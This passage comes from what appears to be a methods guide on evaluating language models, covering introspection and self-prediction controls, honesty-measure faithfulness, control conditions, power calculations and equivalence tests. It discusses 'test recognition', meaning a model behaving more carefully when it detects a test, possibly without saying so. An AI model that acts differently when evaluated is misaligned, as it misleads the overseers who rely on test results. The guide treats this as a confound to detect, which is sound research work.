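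These tests don't show whether the verbaliser used the target's knowledge or its own, because the two started as copies of the same model and knew the same facts. Li and colleagues therefore gave the two models different knowledge by training one or both on invented biographies. The table shows how accurately the tuned verbaliser named six attributes of the invented people, such as their country and favourite food.

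| Which model learned about the people | Accuracy across the six attributes | What a faithful description would give |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% on all six | High accuracy |
| Both | 15% to 33% | High accuracy |
| Verbaliser only | 12% to 45% | No correct answers |

The last row is the most worrying, because the verbaliser attributed facts to a target that had never learned them. The middle row is harder to interpret. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers would be lucky guesses. A probe trained directly on the target's activations did little better, at 18% to 38%, so the activations may have held little information that any method could read.

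Questions on which the target and the verbaliser disagree are the useful test of an honesty measure. When a verbaliser's output describes the target as "knowing" that an answer is false, the description may reflect only the verbaliser's own knowledge. Li and colleagues tested models with about 8 billion parameters. Larger verbalisers trained on more data may do better, but they need the same control.

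### Does a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

Developers can also ask a model about itself, such as whether it would change its answer if a user objected. An accurate reply may come from the model's having some access to its own workings, or from general knowledge of how language models behave.

Binder et al. (2025), in *Looking Inward*, introduced a cross-prediction control. They fine-tuned two models on a record of the first model's behaviour, then asked both to predict properties of the first model's responses to new prompts. If the first model predicts itself better than the second model does, it may have information that the record doesn't contain. The first model did better in experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3 models on simple tasks, but not on more complex tasks or ones that required generalising beyond the training data.

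A comparison in one direction is not enough, because one model may simply be better at prediction. Suppose model A predicts its own behaviour correctly 70% of the time and model B predicts A's 60% of the time. This looks like self-knowledge until we learn that A predicts B's behaviour 75% of the time and B predicts its own only 65%. A is 10 points better whichever model it is predicting. Averaging over both directions removes this difference in ability:

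*own-model advantage* = (*A predicts A* + *B predicts B* − *A predicts B* − *B predicts A*) / 2

Here it is (70 + 65 − 75 − 60) / 2 = 0.

Similarity between models is a harder explanation to rule out. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model may predict itself better than another model predicts it only because the two differ in training or design. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises that work as finding that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model predicts itself no better than this pattern would suggest. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a control in which a model judges a property of its own sentence right after writing it, then judges the sentence again as an outside reader. Because the same model makes both judgments,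 similarity can't explain a difference between them.

A model might also succeed by working out what it would answer and inferring the property from that answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this "self-simulation" does not require the model to be aware of its internal states. It also reports that, in the tests it examined, a simple classifier given only a representation of the input matched the models' reports about themselves. This closely resembles Seo and colleagues' result in hallucination prediction.

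Results from 2026 point in both directions. These favour self-knowledge:

- In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour more than explanations from outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger.
- In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), models estimated the probabilities of their own outputs better than other models could, without any special training (*p* = 0.021).
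- Guo, Ruis and colleagues, in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to explain the behaviour of similar models. The explanations often fitted the trained model's own behaviour better than that of the model it had learned to explain. This happened only while the two models remained similar enough.

Later results are mostly negative:

- In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each was as easy for the other model to predict as for itself.
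- *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent own-model advantage between Qwen and Llama models. General ability seemed to matter at least as much.
- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested twelve models on nine benchmarks, comparing what they said about themselves with an outside view of their behaviour. It concludes that the self-descriptions are generic, and it found no sign that they improve as models become more capable.

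Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict. Two of the negative results concern how a model's behaviour changes with the prompt or carries over to new contexts, which simulating a single answer can't reveal. Two of the positive results concern a model's output probabilities or its explanations of particular responses, where simulation or memory of its own reasoning could help. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also found the advantage in Gemma 3 models, which write no separate reasoning.

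Training can make self-reports more accurate even if models have no special access to themselves. In *Would this change your answer?*, a model trained on the record of its own past behaviour and a model trained on another model's record both improved substantially over the base model. The gain came from evidence about past behaviour, so the self-reports could go out of date if later training changes that behaviour.

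## Designing a study that can attribute a gain

Suppose a company trains an assistant for honesty by rewarding answers that match a supplied document. On a test where every question comes with a document, accuracy rises from 62% to 70%. The company wants to announce that the assistant now reads documents more faithfully. A study to check this claim should start by specifying exactly what it means, because different claims need different controls.

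### State the claim first

The announcement could mean any of these:

- *The assistant's answers change with what the document says.* To test this, compare the original documents with edited ones.
- *Documents make its answers more accurate.* Compare the original documents with ones that lack the answer.
- *Training on documents caused the gain.* Compare the assistant with a copy trained without them.

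Using edited documents to support the claim about accuracy can greatly exaggerate the benefit. Suppose the trained assistant gives the original answer 70% of the time with the original documents, 43% with documents that lack the answer, and 15% with edited documents that support a different answer. Editing lowers the rate by 55 points, but the original documents raise it by only 27 points over documents that lack the answer. The other 28 points arise because the edited documents lead the assistant away from answers it would have got right without help.

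Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, give these quantities names:

- *content sensitivity* = score with the intended content − score with altered content
- *predictive utility* = score with the intended content − score with a suitable reference that lacks it

Some models make predictions from tables of data with help from background knowledge, such as the meaning of each column. In one experiment on health surveys, a model received information about how certain variables relate to each other. Reversing those relations raised its prediction error by 0.183 standard deviations, but the model did no better with the correct relations than with none (a difference of −0.002, with a wide margin of error). Testing only against reversed relations could therefore suggest a benefit that doesn't appear when the model is tested without any. Testing only against corrupted information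 can also hide a benefit. On the Bank dataset, a model did slightly better with shuffled column names than with the right ones, although the right names improved its AUC by 0.089 over neutral labels.

### How often published controls match their claims

In September 2026, Sheem and colleagues audited 25 published comparisons from nine studies of such models. Eighteen came with an explicit claim that some component improves prediction. Of those 18, one had a control that matched the claim, 11 did not, and the published description was unclear on this point for the other 6.

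A matching control had to meet three requirements, which carry over to the assistant:

- *Removal.* The control takes out the component under test. The assistant's replacement document must not contain the answer anywhere, including in a table or footnote.
- *Preservation.* Everything else the model receives stays the same, including the format. The replacement should have the same length, layout and subject as the original.
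- *Setup.* The model and the learning procedure stay the same. For the assistant, so should the instructions and sampling settings.

One study in the audit tested whether column names help, but it failed on preservation. Its version without names also dropped the task description and the wording of some values, so any of these changes could have caused the difference. Deleting the assistant's document has a similar flaw, because it changes the prompt's format as well as its information.

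Sheem and colleagues drew the audit's studies from their own reading on one kind of model, so the results don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. An unmatched control also leaves a claim untested by that comparison, which doesn't make the claim false. The judgements were hard to make, too. When two people first coded all the comparisons separately, they agreed on preservation for only 15 of 25. After they replaced the broad question with six specific checks, their separate verdicts matched for 15 of the 18 claims, and they settled the rest by discussion.

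A component's estimated value depends on the reference used, even among suitable references. Sheem and colleagues tried 24 ways of assigning neutral labels to columns. On four of nine datasets, the estimated benefit of the real names was positive with some labels and negative with others, though the change of sign was statistically clear on only one. The benefit also shrank when the model had other ways to get the information. Averaged over the nine datasets, it fell from 0.088 to 0.007 as the number of labelled examples rose from 0 to 512. Similarly, documents about famous facts will look almost useless when testing the assistant, because it can answer from memory, so the test should include obscure facts and report their results separately.

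### What each explanation predicts

Three explanations could account for the assistant's gain:

- *Grounding.* Training on documents taught it to base its answers on them.
- *Dataset priors.* Training taught it regularities in the questions and answers.
- *Test recognition.* Training taught it to read carefully when a question looks like a test.

The table gives the gain each predicts, measured as the trained version's accuracy minus the base version's under the same condition. With swapped documents, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the edited text.

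| Condition | Grounding | Dataset priors | Test recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document shown | Full gain | Full gain | Full gain |
| Document removed | Little or none | Nearly full | Little or none |
| Document swapped | Clear gain | None, or a loss | Clear gain |
| Documents absent in training, shown at test | Little or none | Nearly full | Nearly full if the training questions still look like tests |
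| Test cues reduced, document shown | Nearly full | Nearly full | Little or none |

The usual score, measured with the document shown, cannot distinguish between the three explanations. Removing the document or swapping it each distinguishes dataset priors from the other two. Both tests are worth running because they fail in different ways. Removal can confuse the assistant, while swapping can make it suspicious of the text.

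Only the condition with fewer test cues can reliably distinguish grounding from test recognition, because an assistant that reads carefully only during tests will still follow swapped documents in a test. To create this condition, researchers can replace exam-style questions with requests like those of real users, and replace tidy, invented documents with ordinary files, while keeping the facts and answers the same.

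Rewriting the questions may also remove regularities that the assistant had learned, so a smaller gain could reflect dataset priors rather than test recognition. Also running the rewritten questions without documents helps distinguish the two. If the gain without documents shrinks too, lost regularities are the more likely cause. A gain that survives the rewriting is weaker evidence than one that disappears, because some cues always remain and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

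Training a version without the documents tests whether the assistant learned anything from them. The study needs this as a separate condition because, as the geometry experiments showed, a model can depend on the evidence at test time without having learned from it in training.

Real gains are often mixtures. These are invented results for the company's study:

| Condition | Base | Trained | Gain |
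|---|---|---|---|
| Document shown | 62% | 70% | 8 |
| Document removed | 40% | 43% | 3 |
| Document swapped | 55% | 59% | 4 |
| Trained without documents, shown at test | 62% | 66% | 4 |
| Test cues reduced, document shown | 61% | 68% | 7 |

Of the 8-point gain, 5 points depend on the evidence and 3 do not. The trained assistant also follows edited documents more often, which dataset priors alone would not predict. Training without documents produced half of the gain, so the documents contributed about 4 points to what the assistant learned. Most of the gain remains when there are fewer test cues. Grounding therefore seems to explain a good part of the improvement, but not all.

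Honesty training can teach an assistant to decline when the answer is missing, so the researchers should ask both versions of the assistant for a best guess when the evidence is removed, and report any remaining refusals separately.

### How many questions the study needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, because they tend to find the same questions hard and much of the noise cancels. The same approach works with the four runs behind an evidence-dependent gain. For each question, score every run 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then calculate:

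*d* = (*trained, shown* − *base, shown*) − (*trained, removed* − *base, removed*)

If the trained version is right only when it has the document and the base version is wrong both times, *d* = (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. The average of *d* over all questions is the evidence-dependent gain, and its standard error is:

*standard error* = *standard deviation of d* / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of questions. Suppose *d* is +1 on 27% of questions, −1 on 22% and 0 on the rest. The average is 5 points and the standard deviation is 0.70. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the study needs:

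*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.7 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,540 questions

The standard error is then 1.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 8.5 points. Treating the four accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions would raise the requirement to about 2,920 questions. Even with the paired calculation, detecting an effect of 3 points instead of 5 takes about 4,270 questions, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

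These figures assume one question per document. If ten questions share a document that the assistant misreads, it may get all ten wrong, so they provide less information than ten questions on separate documents. Calculating the standard error from the totals for each document corrects for this. Miller found that accounting for shared passages roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

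Asking each question several times also helps if the assistant's answers vary between attempts. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cut the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against changing the sampling settings to make the answers less random, because this changes the behaviour under study.

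### Variation between training runs

The standard error above is based on one trained assistant. It measures how much the result might change with different questions, but not whether repeating the training would produce the same gain.

That second kind of variation can be larger. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and some of the starting values. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured.

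A rough formula combines both sources of error:

*standard error*² = *variance across questions* / *questions* + *variance across runs* / *runs*

If the company's evidence-dependent gain varied between runs as much as the Greek scores did, a single run with 1,540 questions would have a standard error of 4.7 points, so the 5-point gain could easily be due to chance. Five runs would reduce the standard error to 2.7 points, which is still slightly too large to rule out a true gain of zero.

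The evidence-dependent gain may vary less between runs than the raw score, because a generally poor run lowers accuracy both with and without documents. The weak Greek run, for example, failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Such a fault would partly cancel when the score without documents is subtracted from the score with them. Checking this requires calculating the gain separately for each run.

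Comparing normal training with training without documents takes more runs, because results vary on both sides. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that if the standard deviation between runs is about 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs of each kind, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99. Large effects need far fewer runs. Ye and colleagues compared training on coordinate plots with training on blank images using four pairs of runs. The difference had a standard deviation of only 1.9 points across the pairs, which gave a 95% interval of 32.3 to 38.4 points.

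Changing only the seed may not capture all the variation. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), the seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in each of three settings. Most of the variance came from which training data the researchers drew and from unexplained differences between runs. If the company plans to reuse its method on new documents, it should draw new training documents for at least some of the repeats.

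### Showing that a difference is small

The company's assistant gained 8 points on the ordinary test and 7 with fewer test cues. These results leave open whether test recognition contributed to the gain. If the standard error is again 1.8 points, the 95% interval for the 1-point difference runs from −2.5 to 4.5. The difference is therefore not statistically significant, but the interval also includes 4 points, which would be half of the 8-point gain. A smaller study would be even more likely to find no significant difference, so such a finding doesn't show that test recognition had no effect.

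An *equivalence test* addresses this. Before seeing the results, the researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, such as 2 points in either direction. They then test whether they can rule out a true difference above +2 and, separately, one below −2. They can claim equivalence only if they rule out both, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. Here that interval is −1.9 to 3.9, so the company can't claim equivalence.

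If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires:

*n* = ((1.64 + 1.28) × *standard deviation* / *margin*)²

Establishing equivalence within a margin of 2 points requires about 10,500 questions if the standard deviation is 0.7. A study with 1,680 questions could establish equivalence only within 5 points, which is as large as the evidence-dependent gain.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) demonstrates that a small difference in scores does not show that two models are equivalent. Two versions of a model, compressed by different methods, differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems. Yet one was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of the problems, and these disagreements nearly cancelled out in the totals. Singh also audited 16 published claims that compression had left a model essentially unchanged, and none had stated in advance the margin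 within which scores would count as equivalent. Singh's own sample sizes are too small because the formula uses 0.84 in place of 1.28. The result has to fall inside both ends of the margin, so the chance of passing is about 60% instead of the stated 80%.

The choice of margin matters as much as the test. Ye and colleagues set theirs at 5 points before their pilot training. The 90% interval for the change in finding named points was −0.3 to 4.0, which passes, but it would have failed with a margin of 3. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin at which the test would pass. For the company's comparison this is 3.9 points, so readers can decide whether an effect of that size would matter.

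### Ceilings and scales

An evidence-dependent gain is a comparison of changes that start from different levels, and a percentage point may not mean the same thing at each level. Suppose the company also runs an easier test. The last column uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one.

| Easier test | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
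|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document shown | 90% | 95% | +5 | +0.75 |
| Document removed | 50% | 57% | +7 | +0.28 |
| Evidence-dependent gain | | | −2 | +0.47 |

The assistant improved more without documents when measured in percentage points, but more with documents when measured in log-odds. Both calculations are correct. The log-odds gain was larger with documents because training halved the assistant's errors with them and removed only 14% of its errors without them.

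*Propensity Inference* (2026) favours odds, arguing that a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than one from 50% to 54%. This makes sense for rare misbehaviour, but log-odds can exaggerate trivial changes near 0% or 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% is 0.70 in log-odds, nearly as much as a rise from 90% to 95%, yet it amounts to only about 15 answers on 1,540 questions. Percentage points are better for estimating how many answers will change for users. The company should choose its main scale in advance and report the other as well.

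The choice of scale often changes only the size of the result. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) measured how much of a benchmark improvement failed to carry over to real data. The share was 78.5% when the improvement was measured in percentage points, 80.3% in log-odds and 60.0% as a reduction in errors.

Neither scale can correct for a test that is too easy. If the base assistant already scores 97% with documents, it can gain at most 3 points there, however much its reading improves. One check is to repeat the analysis without the cases near the top. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) did this when estimating how a model's size changes an effect of language, keeping only models that scored below 90% in English. The pattern remained, but the ceiling on scores seemed to have produced a quarter to a third of the original estimate. For the assistant, it is better to choose harder documents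 before the study starts. The choice should not depend on which questions the trained version gets wrong, since that would bias the measured gain.

### When the weights are closed or retraining costs too much

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that outside researchers can often only send a model questions and read its answers. Some companies have let customers fine-tune closed models, but this access is becoming harder to get. Since May 2026, OpenAI has not let organisations new to its fine-tuning service start training jobs. According to a notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing customers will lose that option after January 6, 2027.

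Four of the five conditions need only questions and answers, so much of the study is still possible. What it can establish depends on the access available:

| Access | Within reach | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the trained version | Whether it uses documents now | Whether training changed this |
| Answers from both versions | How much of the gain depends on documents or visible test cues | Whether documents in training caused the gain |
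| Weights of both versions, no retraining | Which internal states can carry the gain | Whether documents in training caused the gain |

The "before" version is often the hardest part to get. Researchers may have only the company's previous public model, which can differ in size, data and many other kinds of training. They can still measure an evidence-dependent gain between the two releases, but they should credit it to the whole update, not to honesty training.

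The service around a closed model can also affect the results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that safeguards added at deployment can hide what a model can do, and that request limits can leave a study too small for reliable statistics. The company's basic comparison requires 6,160 answers, before any swapped documents or repeated attempts. Researchers should record the exact model versions and dates, and count answers blocked by safeguards as a separate category from wrong answers.

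If the company has the weights but can't do many full training runs, it could train briefly with and without documents, as Ye and colleagues did in their 30-step runs on coordinate plots. A short comparison covers only early training, and effects can change later. Running the control on a smaller model takes even less compute, but the share of the gain that blind training recovers may differ at full size, as it did between the two model sizes in the geometry experiments.

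Even without retraining, the company could report all four accuracies, the evidence-dependent gain with its interval, and the results with swapped documents and fewer test cues. With the invented numbers, it could say that the assistant's accuracy rose by 8 points and that about 5 of those points appeared only when it had the document, but not that training on documents taught the assistant to read them.
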